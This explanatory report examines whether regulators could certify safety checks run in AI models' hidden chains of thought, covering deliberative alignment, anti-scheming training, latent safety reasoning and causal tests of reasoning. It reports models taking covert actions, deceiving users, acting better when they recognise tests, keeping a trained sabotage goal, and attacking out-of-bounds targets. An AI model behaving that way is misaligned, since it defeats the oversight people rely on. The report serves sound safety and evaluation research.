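# Can regulators certify a safety mechanism that runs inside an AI model's hidden reasoning?

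## What is a safety mechanism inside hidden reasoning, and what would it mean to certify one?

A reasoning model is a language model that its developer has trained to produce intermediate steps before it answers or acts. When these steps are written as text, they are called the model's chain of thought. Several leading developers don't show this text to users, which makes it hidden reasoning. Some also train their models to check in this reasoning whether safety rules allow an answer or action before proceeding. This check is an in-reasoning safety mechanism. Certifying one would mean that an authorised body, the certifier, formally states that the mechanism meets a written requirement, so that buyers, insurers and courts could rely on the statement without seeing the reasoning.

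### Reasoning models and their chains of thought

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, brought reasoning models to a wide public in September 2024 with o1. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) describes how o1 was trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, until it learned to break hard steps into simpler ones, notice its own mistakes and try another approach when the first one failed. On a 2024 qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, while GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 12%.

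Most chains of thought are mundane. *Thinking Mode*, a guide from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, contains a sample in which a user asks for tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou. The model first writes, "I need to get tomorrow's date first, then call the weather function." It looks up the date, writes another line of reasoning, looks up the weather and answers. On harder problems the text gets much longer. OpenAI tells customers to expect from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

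Hidden reasoning also includes latent reasoning, which takes place in the model's internal numbers and never becomes text, so no policy on disclosing text would reveal it. Faithfulness, the degree to which the written reasoning reflects what actually produced the answer, is a separate question.

### What users get instead

OpenAI does not return the raw chain of thought of its commercial models. Developers can request a summary, but for the latest models they may first have to verify their organisation. If a developer tells OpenAI to store nothing, the reasoning comes back as an encrypted block. The developer cannot read it but can send it with the next message so the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. OpenAI reports how many reasoning tokens the model used, because developers pay for them.

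Anthropic follows much the same practice. According to its developer guide, *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw text of the reasoning. On recent Claude models, including Claude Fable 5.2, customers receive an empty field and an encrypted copy of the reasoning unless they request a summary, which a different model writes. Some models may also refuse a request to spell out their internal reasoning in the answer. Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series, describes a similar arrangement. Customers receive only the answer by default and can request a summary, and an encrypted "signature" carries the reasoning from one turn to the next.

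By contrast, the services of DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, two Chinese companies that publish their models' weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), return the chain of thought as readable text beside the answer. A user in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Purpose of response.reasoning_text* notes that gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI has released, also gives full access to its reasoning. Hiding gpt-oss's reasoning would achieve little anyway, since people who run the model on their own machines can read whatever it writes.

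Closed models now show less of their reasoning than they used to. The Amazon Web Services page *Differences in thinking across model versions* records that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models returned summaries. Anthropic's newest models now return an empty reasoning field by default.

A summary of a model's reasoning is weak evidence for a certifier. Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas, but an outsider would need the original to check. A Social Science Research Council post, *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025), complained that no tools existed for measuring how well summaries match the full text. A reader of the summary cannot tell whether the summarising model left out the only sentence in which the reasoning model checked a safety rule, or played down a check that went badly.

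### Why developers withhold the text

Of the reasons for hiding a model's reasoning, preventing copying has the most recent evidence behind it. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one, and a written-out chain of thought is especially good training material because it contains the method as well as the result. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It says that some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, and that Moonshot AI at one stage tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000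 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US House committee that same month, according to Just Security. These are accusations by companies against their competitors, and the companies hold most of the evidence. Still, the worry clearly affects their products. OpenAI, for instance, removes old reasoning from a conversation when the customer switches to a different family of models, and describes this as one of its safeguards against distillation.

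Developers also hide reasoning because it can contain unsafe content. A model deciding whether to answer a question about poisons may write things in its reasoning that its developer would never allow in an answer. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it did not want to show users an "unaligned chain of thought."

The remaining reason to hide the chain of thought is that publishing it gives the developer a motive to train it to look good, and that training makes it a worse guide to what the model is doing. OpenAI found that models can learn to hide their intentions and still misbehave when their chains of thought are under strong direct supervision. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, declined to recommend publishing chains of thought. Its *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) argues that developers should be free of outside pressure to "sanitize" them.

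Not everyone accepts this trade-off. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Willison (2024) called the policy a big step backwards because customers pay for reasoning they cannot inspect. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* proposed graduated access, with full reasoning for businesses in critical fields and auditable records for regulators.

Two of the three reasons for hiding the chain of thought, copying and unsafe content, are arguments against showing it publicly. In principle, a certifier bound to secrecy could address both concerns. The third reason, the worry about pressure, applies to certifiers as well. If a developer can sell its model only when an inspector likes what the chain of thought contains, the developer has the same motive to polish the text that secrecy was supposed to remove.

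### The safety step, the monitor and the filter

Suppose a company lets an AI agent, a model that can take actions on a computer, work in its mail, calendar and client database. An employee asks it to clear out old client records. The agent's developer has trained it to check in its hidden reasoning, before it deletes anything, whether the deletion is irreversible and whether someone with the authority to order it has done so. If a backup exists, the agent may go ahead. If the records would be permanently lost and nobody with authority has approved the deletion, it has to stop and ask. The employee sees only the outcome, either a shorter list of records or a question in the chat window.

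The agent's own check is the in-reasoning safety mechanism. The same weights that draft the company's emails carry out the check, which has no separate program file. It happens only when the model reasons through it. Developers can train this check into a model, for example by deliberative alignment, which teaches a model the safety rules and how to reason from them. A customer can also write the rule into the agent's instructions.

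A monitor is a separate system that watches the agent. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) defines the most relevant kind here as any automated system that reads a reasoning model's chain of thought and flags potentially harmful interactions. In the office, a second model might read the agent's reasoning and alert a manager when the agent tries to delete records without having considered whether it is authorised to.

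An output filter checks an agent's output without looking at its reasoning. For example, a filter between the agent and a database might block any command that deletes more than a hundred records until a human confirms it.

People mix these up partly because developers discuss them together. OpenAI's 2024 announcement gave two safety benefits of chains of thought in a single sentence: people can observe the model's thinking, which a monitor needs, and a model that reasons about safety rules copes better with unfamiliar situations, which concerns the model's own step. These benefits seem to place conflicting demands on training. OpenAI reported that it had integrated its policies into o1's chain of thought, but a few paragraphs later said that, to keep the text useful for monitoring, it "cannot train any policy compliance or user preferences onto the chain of thought". The statements could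 both be true if OpenAI teaches the model the rules and rewards safe answers but doesn't grade the reasoning in between. OpenAI's more recent *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* treats safety training, behavioural testing and chain-of-thought monitoring as separate layers of defence.

The certificate in question here covers only the model's own step. A certifier can test a filter like other software, by sending it commands and seeing which ones get through. A monitor is also separate from the model, and it matters here mainly because it can supply evidence about the step inside the model. OpenAI reported in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) that watching the reasoning can catch misbehaviour far better than watching actions and outputs alone.

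That evidence is probably weaker in the office agent's case. Korbak argues for monitoring on the grounds that today's models have to write down their reasoning when a task is hard enough, because their architecture limits how much sequential reasoning they can do without text. The Frontier Model Forum says monitoring will miss harms that need no complex reasoning. Deleting a folder is easy, so an agent could decide to do it, or decide that it has permission, without writing anything about it. The certifier then couldn't tell whether the agent had skipped the check or done it without writing it down.

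### Certification and its neighbours

People often use "certified" loosely to mean "somebody checked it". Kinds of assurance differ in who gives the assurance and what others may do based on it.

| Kind of assurance | Who gives it | What it would amount to for the office agent |
|---|---|---|
| Certification | A public body, or a private one with accreditation | A formal statement that the agent meets a written requirement on deletions |
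| Audit | An examiner, from inside or outside the company | A report of what the examiner found, which need not end in a pass or a fail |
| Licensing | The state | Permission to sell or operate the agent, where doing so without permission is illegal |
| Self-declaration | The developer | The developer's own statement that the agent meets the requirement |
| Voluntary evaluation | Outside testers whom the developer lets in | Test results, on terms that the developer has accepted |

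In practice they combine. A certifier may base its decision on an audit, and a licensing authority may require a certificate before granting permission. Much of what the industry proposes for hidden reasoning is self-declaration. The Frontier Model Forum, for example, wants developers to test how readable and faithful their models' reasoning is and to report the scores in the documents released with each model.

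Certification requires more trust than an audit report does. Readers of an audit report can weigh its findings, but a certificate reduces them to a yes, and most people who act on it never see them. A sceptical buyer can take an ordinary product apart to check it, but the buyer of the office agent cannot open the encrypted block. If the certificate is wrong, that buyer will probably find out only after the records are gone.

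### What the certificate would be about

A certifier could certify the office agent's behaviour by giving it a large number of deletion requests and checking that it deleted irrecoverable records without authorisation in fewer than a stated share of them. The certifier would not need to see the agent's reasoning, but the certificate would apply only to situations like those in the test.

A certificate could instead cover the mechanism. It would then certify that the agent performs the check and that the result decides whether it deletes. If the agent would go ahead whatever it concluded about authorisation, its written reasoning is not a safety mechanism, however careful it is. Certifying the mechanism is attractive because a working check should also protect records in circumstances that no tester thought of, if OpenAI is right that reasoning about rules carries over to unfamiliar situations.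 OpenAI's early evidence is encouraging. On its harder set of harmful prompts, the share of safe responses rose from 71% with GPT-4o to 93% with o1-preview, an early version of o1. But those two models differ in far more than whether they reason about safety rules, so the result does not show that this reasoning caused the improvement.

Or the certificate could cover the developer's process, confirming that the company wrote down the rule, trained for it, tests each new version and investigates failures. An inspector can establish all this from documents and interviews. This is the easiest of the three to certify, but it reveals the least about any particular agent.

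Each can hold without the others. The office agent might never have wrongly deleted a record only because its account lacks permission to delete anything, so the mechanism has never prevented a deletion. It might check carefully every time and still destroy the records because it relies on a backup that the company cancelled last year. And a developer can follow an exemplary process and still ship a model that sometimes skips the check.

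Of the three, the mechanism is also the most sensitive to settings. OpenAI and Anthropic let customers choose how much a model reasons, and some models let them turn reasoning off. Even with reasoning on, Anthropic's models can skip it when a request looks simple, and a risky request such as "Delete last year's files" can look simple. A check that exists only inside the reasoning does not run when the model skips reasoning or has it turned off. A certificate would therefore have to name the model version and settings it covers, and somebody would have to make sure that the customer never changes them.

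## How do these mechanisms work?

The best-documented way to train a safety check into a model's reasoning is deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in December 2024 for its o-series models (o1 and its successors). In earlier methods, people or another AI used written rules to label answers as better or worse, and the model, which was not shown the rules, had to infer them from the labels. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes training a model on the text of the rules so that it can recall the relevant ones and reason about them before it answers.

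### Deliberative alignment, step by step

OpenAI starts with a reasoning model it has trained to be helpful, without any safety training. It also needs a specification, a set of safety rules people have written in ordinary language for different kinds of request.

To make training examples, OpenAI gives the model a request together with the rules for that kind of request. The model writes a chain of thought that applies the rules, then an answer. A second model, also given the rules, scores the results, and OpenAI discards the low-scoring ones. OpenAI then deletes the rules from the remaining examples and trains the model to reproduce the reasoning and the answer from the request alone. Through this supervised fine-tuning, the model learns both the rules and how to reason from them.

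In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model responds to further requests, and the scoring model, which still has the rules, rewards responses that comply. Nobody has to write or label the examples by hand.

In OpenAI's sample from o1, a user uses a simple letter-substitution cipher to ask how to take website payments that the police can't trace. In its chain of thought, o1 decodes the question, notes that the user wants to avoid law enforcement, writes "Let's check the policy", and concludes that it has to refuse. The user sees a one-line refusal.

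OpenAI reported that o1 beat GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro both at refusing malicious requests and at answering harmless ones that look suspicious. The models differ in many ways besides their safety training, as did o1-preview and GPT-4o in OpenAI's earlier comparison.

### Which stages grade the reasoning

OpenAI filters for examples whose chain of thought applies the rules well, then fine-tunes the model to write similar reasoning. In reinforcement learning, the scoring model receives only the request and the final answer, according to BlueDot Impact, an organisation that teaches courses on AI safety. Leaving the reasoning out of the scoring avoids the training pressure that can teach a model to hide its intentions.

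In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model to write reasoning that cites rules, so OpenAI's 2024 statement that it could not train policy compliance onto the chain of thought makes sense only for reinforcement learning. When a certifier finds a chain of thought that quotes the right rule, it is there partly because the developer taught the model to produce such text, so the quotation alone does not show that the rule changed the answer.

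### What later work added

Other researchers have since varied this method. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) adds past cases to the written rules. In *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026), the model calls a function while reasoning to retrieve the relevant policy text, so it doesn't have to remember the rules. A certifier might prefer this version because a log of the calls would show when the model retrieved a rule, without relying on the model's own account, though the log wouldn't show whether the model then followed the rule.

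Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, studied how much of a model's old behaviour survives the training. They trained six small open models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on examples written by larger reasoning models. The small models learned to reason about safety but still gave some unsafe answers, often with safety reasoning attached. When the researchers gave a model each harmful request eight times, it answered safely more than half the time on many of the requests it had failed on a single try. The result of a test that uses each request only once therefore depends on chance as well as training.

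The model's internal states for unsafe answers also stayed closer to those of the original model, before any deliberative alignment. Pathmanathan and Huang used this to pick, from eight candidate answers, the one least like the original model. That cut the success rate of attacks by 28% to 35% on three benchmarks, and lowered scores by about 8% on a maths test and 11% on a general-knowledge test. Reinforcement learning didn't remove the pattern. OpenAI's models are far larger and learned from examples that a model of their own kind had written, so the size of the effect may be different for them. But the study gives an inspector a reason to ask for the original model as well as the finished one.

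### The test against covert rule-breaking

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, tried the method on the harder problem of models that break rules and hide it. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines covert actions as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. The researchers used these actions as a proxy for scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developer's aims while secretly pursuing others.

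Researchers started from the public versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and wrote a new specification of about a page. Its main rule forbids covert actions and strategic deception. Other rules require the model to treat doubtful cases as violations, to refuse and escalate when it can't comply, and to reject any rationalisation for an exception.

In the talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, Apollo researcher Hobbhahn (2025) explains the training tasks. Each had a rule that the model more or less had to break in secret to finish the task, and the right response was to decline. A model could pass all of these by refusing everything, so the researchers added near-identical tasks in which it could resolve the conflict honestly. They kept only examples with both good reasoning and good actions, and in reinforcement learning they rewarded only the actions. Hobbhahn acknowledges that the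 fine-tuning still puts some pressure on the chain of thought.

The training covered one narrow kind of covert rule-breaking. The tests covered many more, including sabotage, deliberate underperformance and gaming of the scoring, across 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments. Different researchers built these independently of the training tasks. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) gives the rates for both models:

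| | o3 before | o3 after | o4-mini before | o4-mini after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions | 13% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Reasoning that explicitly mentions being tested | 2.3% | 4.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

That is about a 30-fold reduction, on tasks unlike those in training. Staff read every chain of thought that accompanied a suspected covert action, which took about six people several days, and counted only cases where the text made the intention unmistakable. Hobbhahn estimated that a looser count would roughly double all the figures. The strict count guards against false alarms, but it depends on what the models write. If training had taught a model to deceive without spelling out its intention, the count would have recorded that as an improvement.

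The gain was much smaller in more ordinary conversations. Deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2% in a set of chats that OpenAI built to represent real use, where a model might, for instance, claim to have fixed code that it hadn't. OpenAI measured deception differently here, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the others. It doesn't fully understand why the drop was smaller. This result probably matters more to a certifier, since customers will mostly use the model in conversations like these.

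In some of the remaining failures, the chain of thought never mentioned the specification. In others, it cited the specification correctly, but the model deceived anyway. Very rarely, the model invented a principle, such as a version of the main rule that required it to lie. An inspector who searched only for citations would miss the last two kinds of failure.

The researchers also trained a version of o4-mini to have a secret goal, sabotaging its successor, and then applied the anti-scheming training. This largely suppressed the goal, and the model sometimes announced its sabotage instead of hiding it. When the researchers probed further, they still found covert attempts. Nobody had trained or told the model to resist the anti-scheming training, so the experiment provides little evidence about how the training would affect a model that does resist.

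Later training weakened the mechanism somewhat. After a large amount of additional reinforcement learning, mainly on coding, o4-mini's rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, still far below its rate before the safety training. The model cited the specification in 65.8% of cases, down from 81.5%, and began to treat the rules as slightly less binding. Apollo Research concluded that the method as studied would not be sufficient for future models.

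### How much came from recognising the test

A model that behaves well only when it notices a test would also have shown a large drop in covert actions. To check whether noticing a test changes behaviour, the researchers edited o3's chains of thought. According to Hobbhahn's figures, covert actions rose from 13% to 24% when they removed remarks about being tested and let the model continue. When they inserted such remarks where there were none, covert actions fell from 24% to 18%. Recognising the test therefore makes the model behave better, and the anti-scheming training made recognition more common.

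Recognition of testing, at least where o3 states it in the text, can't explain most of the drop in o3's covert actions. After training, o3 mentioned being tested in 4.5% of samples. Even if every one of those samples would otherwise have contained a covert action, that would account for only 4.5 of the 12.6 percentage points by which the rate fell. For o4-mini, the same worst case accounts for 5.5 of 8.4 points, which is more than half. The true contribution is probably well below either figure, because inserting a remark about testing removed only a quarter of o3's covert actions.

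But these limits apply only to recognition that the model writes down. The researchers counted a sample only if the model plainly wrote that its alignment or honesty was under test, and left out vaguer remarks about simulations. A model might also respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. Hobbhahn thought it very likely that recognition could not explain the whole improvement, and the arithmetic for o3 supports that, but nobody has shown how much of the improvement comes from unwritten recognition.

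### Safety reasoning that is never written down

In *Resolving the Security-Auditability Dilemma with Auditable Latent Chain-of-Thought Alignment*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) propose a method called ALCA. It moves the safety check from text into latent reasoning and translates it back into text only for an auditor.

The designers of these mechanisms see two problems with written safety reasoning. First, attackers who can read it can use it to improve their next attempt. In one experiment, attacks that adapted to the model's responses succeeded 76.3% of the time when the reasoning was visible and 25.9% when it was hidden. Second, the model itself can still read the reasoning even when it is hidden from users. In one example, a model asked about explosives wrote out dangerous details while considering the request, decided to refuse, and then repeated some of those details in its refusal.

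ALCA has three parts. The first is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal state after each step of reasoning. If the probe estimates a probability above 0.5 that the next step concerns safety, the model switches to latent reasoning.

A language model normally turns its internal state into a token and then takes that token as its next input. In latent mode, it skips the token and uses the state itself, a long list of numbers, as its next input. It does this six times by default and then goes back to generating tokens.

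A supervisor who wants to see what happened uses the decoder, which converts the stored latent states into readable text. The decoder is the same model, switched into decoding mode by a special input. Users can't type this input because it is a learned list of numbers.

The latent steps and the decoder train together, on a sum of three penalties:

L = L_latent + λ·L_causal + β·L_decode

L_latent measures how far the last latent state is from the state that a teacher model reaches after reading the same safety step as text. L_causal grows when the text that follows departs from the reference text. L_decode grows when the decoded text departs from the written safety step. The constants λ and β weight the second and third penalties.

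On three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, attacks succeeded 9.0% of the time on average against ALCA, 21.7% against a method with visible safety reasoning, and 58.2% against the undefended models. Hiding the visible method's written reasoning from users lowered its average to 15.7%, so nearly half of ALCA's advantage over that method comes from hiding the reasoning, which commercial developers already do. ALCA was also almost twice as fast as the same method with its safety reasoning written out.

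### Is the decoded text accurate?

Wang and colleagues had the model write out its safety reasoning with latent mode off, then ran the same prompts with latent mode on. They compared the decoded text with the written version, which served as the original. They report an average semantic similarity of 0.96, where 1 would mean the same meaning. Scores for matching words and sentence structure were 0.86 and 0.91.

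The scores show that the decoder produces roughly what the model would have written, which is what its training rewarded. They don't measure how the latent states affected the answer, which is what the auditor wants to know. The latent states carry information about the user's request, so a decoder could score well by inferring the topic and producing the safety reasoning that usually goes with it. Similarity scores can also miss a difference in the conclusion, since a long passage that ends "so I may proceed" can score close to one that ends "so I must refuse".

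In one of the paper's experiments, a version trained with L_latent but without L_causal still learned to resist attacks, but the accuracy of its decoded text collapsed partway through training. A model can therefore behave safely while the text that an auditor reads is wrong. Someone looking only at behaviour wouldn't have noticed the collapse, which the full method avoided. The paper calls the latent process "fully auditable", but acknowledges in its limitations section that a reconstructed explanation may differ from the actual internal cause. Better evidence would come from altering the latent states and checking whether the decoded text and the answer change together.

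### A legal duty that the mechanism could serve

These methods don't settle which rules a model should apply. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose the law in *Law-Following AI*. They argue that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal actions, even when the person they work for orders those actions or would benefit from them. They contrast these agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their users and obey the law only when breaking it isn't worth the risk. A henchman may look law-abiding for long stretches, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit.

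The proposal concentrates on central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law, and allows that an agent might sometimes take an action of doubtful legality. The case for it is strongest for agents that exercise government power. The proposal's authors are unsure when private companies should face the same requirement. The law would treat agents as "legal actors", which have duties and can breach them, without needing to give them rights or legal personhood.

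Older proposals for law-abiding machines assumed that programmers would have to translate statutes into code. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that language models can read the statutes as they are. Deliberative alignment is therefore an obvious candidate for building such machines, with law in place of a company's safety policy. But the law is much longer than a company policy, and it changes, so an agent that looks up the current rule would probably work better than one that has to remember it.

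The duty could fall on whoever develops, possesses, deploys or uses an agent. Lawmakers could impose liability after an agent breaks the law, but O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that this is enough where the stakes are high, because violations may be hard to detect and legal immunities often protect governments from lawsuits. For those settings they propose testing agents before deployment and permitting only those that reach a minimum score. For private developers they also consider a lighter duty to disclose which laws their agents are instructed to follow and how reliably the agents follow them.

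A minimum score would run into the same difficulty as the anti-scheming study, because a henchman that recognises a test has a strong reason to obey the law during it. The proposal depends on distinguishing agents by why they obey, which a behaviour score doesn't measure.

### What an inspector could examine

The evidence differs from design to design.

| Evidence | Deliberative alignment | ALCA | Law-following AI |
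|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The written safety rules | The labels that mark which reasoning steps concern safety | The laws covered, and what the agent should do when in doubt |
| Training data | Examples that cite the rules, and the scores used to filter them | Written safety reasoning that the latent steps and decoder learned to match | Lawful and unlawful versions of the same task |
| Traces | Chains of thought | Decoded text, and a log of when the probe fired | Reasoning about legality, and any record of laws looked up |
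| Weights | The finished model and the original it came from | The probe, the latent states and the decoder | Whatever the chosen training method leaves to inspect |
| Behaviour | Repeated trials on unfamiliar tasks | The same trials with latent mode on and off | Trials where breaking the law would help the user |

The office agent described earlier runs a check before deleting client records. The check's specification is the easiest thing to inspect, and reading it alone could expose a fault. It might not say who has authority, or it might let the agent rely on a backup without checking that the backup still exists.

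The inspector would check the training data for pairs of requests that differ only in whether someone with authority approved the deletion. If the approved requests are missing, the agent may have learned to refuse all deletions, and the company will soon look for a way to turn the check off.

Traces can be hard to interpret. The inspector could count how many deletions have a chain of thought that cites the rule, but a missing citation doesn't necessarily mean the model misbehaved. After its additional coding training, o4-mini cited its specification in only about two-thirds of cases, yet it took covert actions in just 0.8%. The text can also be hard to follow. Hobbhahn described o3's reasoning as full of odd vocabulary, with one transcript about as long as *Macbeth*, and said that the action at the end didn't always follow from the reasoning.

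If the office agent used ALCA, the inspector would worry first about the probe. Wang and colleagues tested it on harmful and harmless prompts, and it caught 99% of the harmful ones. But the instruction "Delete last year's files" doesn't sound harmful, so the probe might miss it. If it does, the agent does no latent safety reasoning and the decoder has nothing to translate.

With access to the weights, the inspector could confirm that the agent in the office is the version that passed the tests, with no further training. The coding training that weakened o4-mini's rules was unrelated to deception, so a supplier could make a similar change without suspecting that it affected safety.

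Behavioural trials would need many requests, each repeated several times, because even a low failure rate can cause harm. At a failure rate of 0.4%, a thousand unauthorised deletion requests would lead to about four sets of lost records.

A duty to follow the law would change what counts as a failure. Suppose a manager with full authority tells the agent to delete emails that a court has ordered the company to keep. The office agent's existing rule would allow the deletion because the manager approved it. A law-following agent would have to refuse. To test whether it does, the inspector would need trials in which the person giving the order has the authority to give it, wants the illegal result, and seems unlikely to be caught.

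## Does the written reasoning show what the mechanism did?

Suppose an inspector reads the office agent's chain of thought and finds the sentence "Nobody with authority has approved this, so I must ask first", followed by a question to the employee. The sentence may not have led to the question, although it appears to have. The agent may have settled on asking before it wrote anything, then added the sentence because its training examples put such sentences before such questions. Or the word "permanently" in the request may have triggered the sentence and the question separately. In either case, the agent would have asked even if its reasoning had contained the opposite sentence.

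A model can also consider a rule in its reasoning and still break it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, the safety document for a model released in September 2026, includes tests by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body. The institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises with some targets out of bounds. In a subset of runs especially likely to lead it astray, Astra considered the limits in its chain of thought every time but still often attacked targets outside them. Astra also often considered that the environment might be simulated, so it may have thought the limits didn't matter. UK AISI is still studying how far that explains the result.

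The wording of the instructions made a clear difference, though. Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The behaviour changed when the researchers changed the rule, which is good evidence that the rule influenced it, and reading the chains of thought could not have established that influence.

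### Editing, deleting and replacing the reasoning

Researchers can apply the same approach to the reasoning itself. They stop the model after it has reasoned, change the text, and let it continue from the altered version. In the anti-scheming study, researchers did this with o3's remarks about being tested, and o3's behaviour changed, which showed that the remarks had some effect.

For the office agent, an inspector could make three kinds of change.

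| Change | Example | Expected result if the written check decides | How the result could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | Turn "no backup exists" into "a backup exists" | The agent goes ahead with the deletion | The agent may look for the backup again and correct the text |
| Delete | Remove the passage about authorisation | The agent deletes without permission more often | The agent may repeat the check internally |
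| Replace | Insert the reasoning from an approved request | The agent behaves as if it had approval | The agent may notice that the text doesn't fit the request |

A changed action is easier to interpret than an unchanged one. If, over many runs, the agent deletes the records only when its written reasoning has been edited, the text affected its decision. If it behaves the same either way, the text may have had no effect, or the agent may have another way of reaching the same decision. Having another way could make the agent safer, since it might still ask for permission after someone removed its reasoning, but a certificate stating that the written check makes it safe would be false.

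These edits also put words into the reasoning that the model would not have written, and it may treat them differently from its own. An inspector would therefore also want to make harmless edits, such as rewording a sentence without changing its meaning, to see how much editing alone affects the model.

### The CoT Mediation Index

In *Bypassing the Rationale*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) made the replacement inside the model and left the text unchanged. A language model consists of a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a hidden state, a list of numbers that the layer updates and passes to the next layer. When a layer updates a token's state, it can use the states of earlier tokens, which is how reasoning can affect the answer that follows.

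The researchers prepared two prompts for each question, one with reasoning material before the answer and one without. They ran the model on both and recorded the hidden states. Then they used a method called activation patching, in which they reran the version with reasoning but overwrote the reasoning tokens' hidden states at one layer with states from the other run. If the answer depends on the overwritten states, its probability should fall. They measured the fall in the logarithm of that probability and called it Δ_cot.

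Overwriting hidden states anywhere can damage a model's work, so they also patched the same number of randomly chosen tokens outside the reasoning, typically in eight random draws, and averaged the falls to get Δ_ctrl. The CoT Mediation Index (CMI) for the layer compares the two:

CMI = max(0, Δ_cot − Δ_ctrl) / (Δ_cot + Δ_ctrl)

If patching the reasoning lowers the log-probability by 0.6 and patching other tokens lowers it by 0.2, the index is 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5. If both lower it by 0.3, the index is 0, because the reasoning tokens mattered no more than the others. The index is also set to 0 when the two falls add up to less than 0.0001, and the denominator has a minimum of 0.001. "Bypass" is 1 minus the index.

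The index is a ratio, so it doesn't show how large the effect was. Falls of 0.006 and 0.002 also produce an index of 0.5, although neither is likely to change an answer. A certifier would need the raw falls too.

Sathyanarayanan and colleagues repeated this at every layer of 11 small open models, using 20 yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer. In most models, the reasoning mattered in only a few layers. These were the first three layers in DialoGPT-large and two near the top in phi-1_5. Averaged over all layers, the index was 0.082 for Phi-4-mini-reasoning, which its developer trained specifically to reason, and 0.0065 for phi-4, a model nearly four times the size. A mixture-of-experts model, which sends different tokens through different specialised parts of the network, had the highest average, 0.123. Qwen3-4B scored zero at every layer.

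The researchers suggest that training for reasoning, not size alone, makes a model depend more on its reasoning text. The Phi comparison fits this, but Alibaba also trained its Qwen3 models to reason, and two of them scored zero or close to it. The published results also list identical figures for phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B, which looks like a copying mistake. The safer conclusion is that models differ a lot, so a certifier couldn't apply one model's result to another.

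### What the bypass cases mean

In another experiment, on 20 school maths problems, DialoGPT-large's index ranged from 0 to 0.868. Problems that needed more intermediate calculation tended to score higher. Five problems scored 0. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues call these "pure bypass", meaning that the reasoning looks plausible and the answer is right but doesn't depend on the reasoning.

The experiment does not fully support that reading. The prompts gave DialoGPT-large, a chatbot model from 2019, the dataset's reasoning for these problems and ended with the dataset's correct answer. The experiment therefore tested whether a model uses reasoning written by someone else, and the result could be different for reasoning the model produces itself.

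A low index at one layer also doesn't show that the model ignored the text. The model may read the reasoning in an early layer and copy what it needs into the hidden states of later tokens. Patching the reasoning tokens at a later layer then changes nothing, even though the reasoning influenced the answer. The researchers acknowledge this. A zero means that the answer no longer depends on those token positions at that layer, so an inspector has to look at the index across all layers before suspecting a bypass.

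On ten questions about common misconceptions, each tested with a true and a false answer, 17 of the 20 scores were exactly zero. This is the most dramatic result but also the weakest, because the only "reasoning" in those prompts was the sentence "Let's think step by step," which left hardly anything to bypass.

The method is more useful to a certifier than these particular numbers. An inspector with white-box access could patch only the tokens in which the office agent considers authorisation, and measure how the probabilities of deleting and asking change. That would test the link between the check and the action. The test would need the agent's own reasoning, many more than 20 prompts, and a lot of computing time, since every layer requires its own set of runs.

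### Can a reader tell what the model did?

OpenAI measures monitorability, which is less demanding than faithfulness. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask whether a monitor can predict a particular fact about a model's behaviour from its reasoning. They regard complete faithfulness as too strict a requirement for a useful monitor, and as hard or impossible to measure. They give the example of a model that does a long multiplication and never writes down that 2 × 2 = 4. Its chain of thought is not fully faithful, but a monitor that can work out 2 × 2 for itself can still follow the working. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability more broadly, as how well people can tell what a system is doing from any available evidence, including its actions.

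OpenAI's evaluation suite has three kinds of test:

- In an intervention test, researchers change something in the task, for instance by adding a hint, and ask the monitor whether the change influenced the answer.
- In a process test, the task has only a few valid solutions, such as a maths problem that requires certain theorems, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- In an outcome-property test, the model's output has a property that researchers can check, such as whether its code cheats, and the monitor has to predict it.

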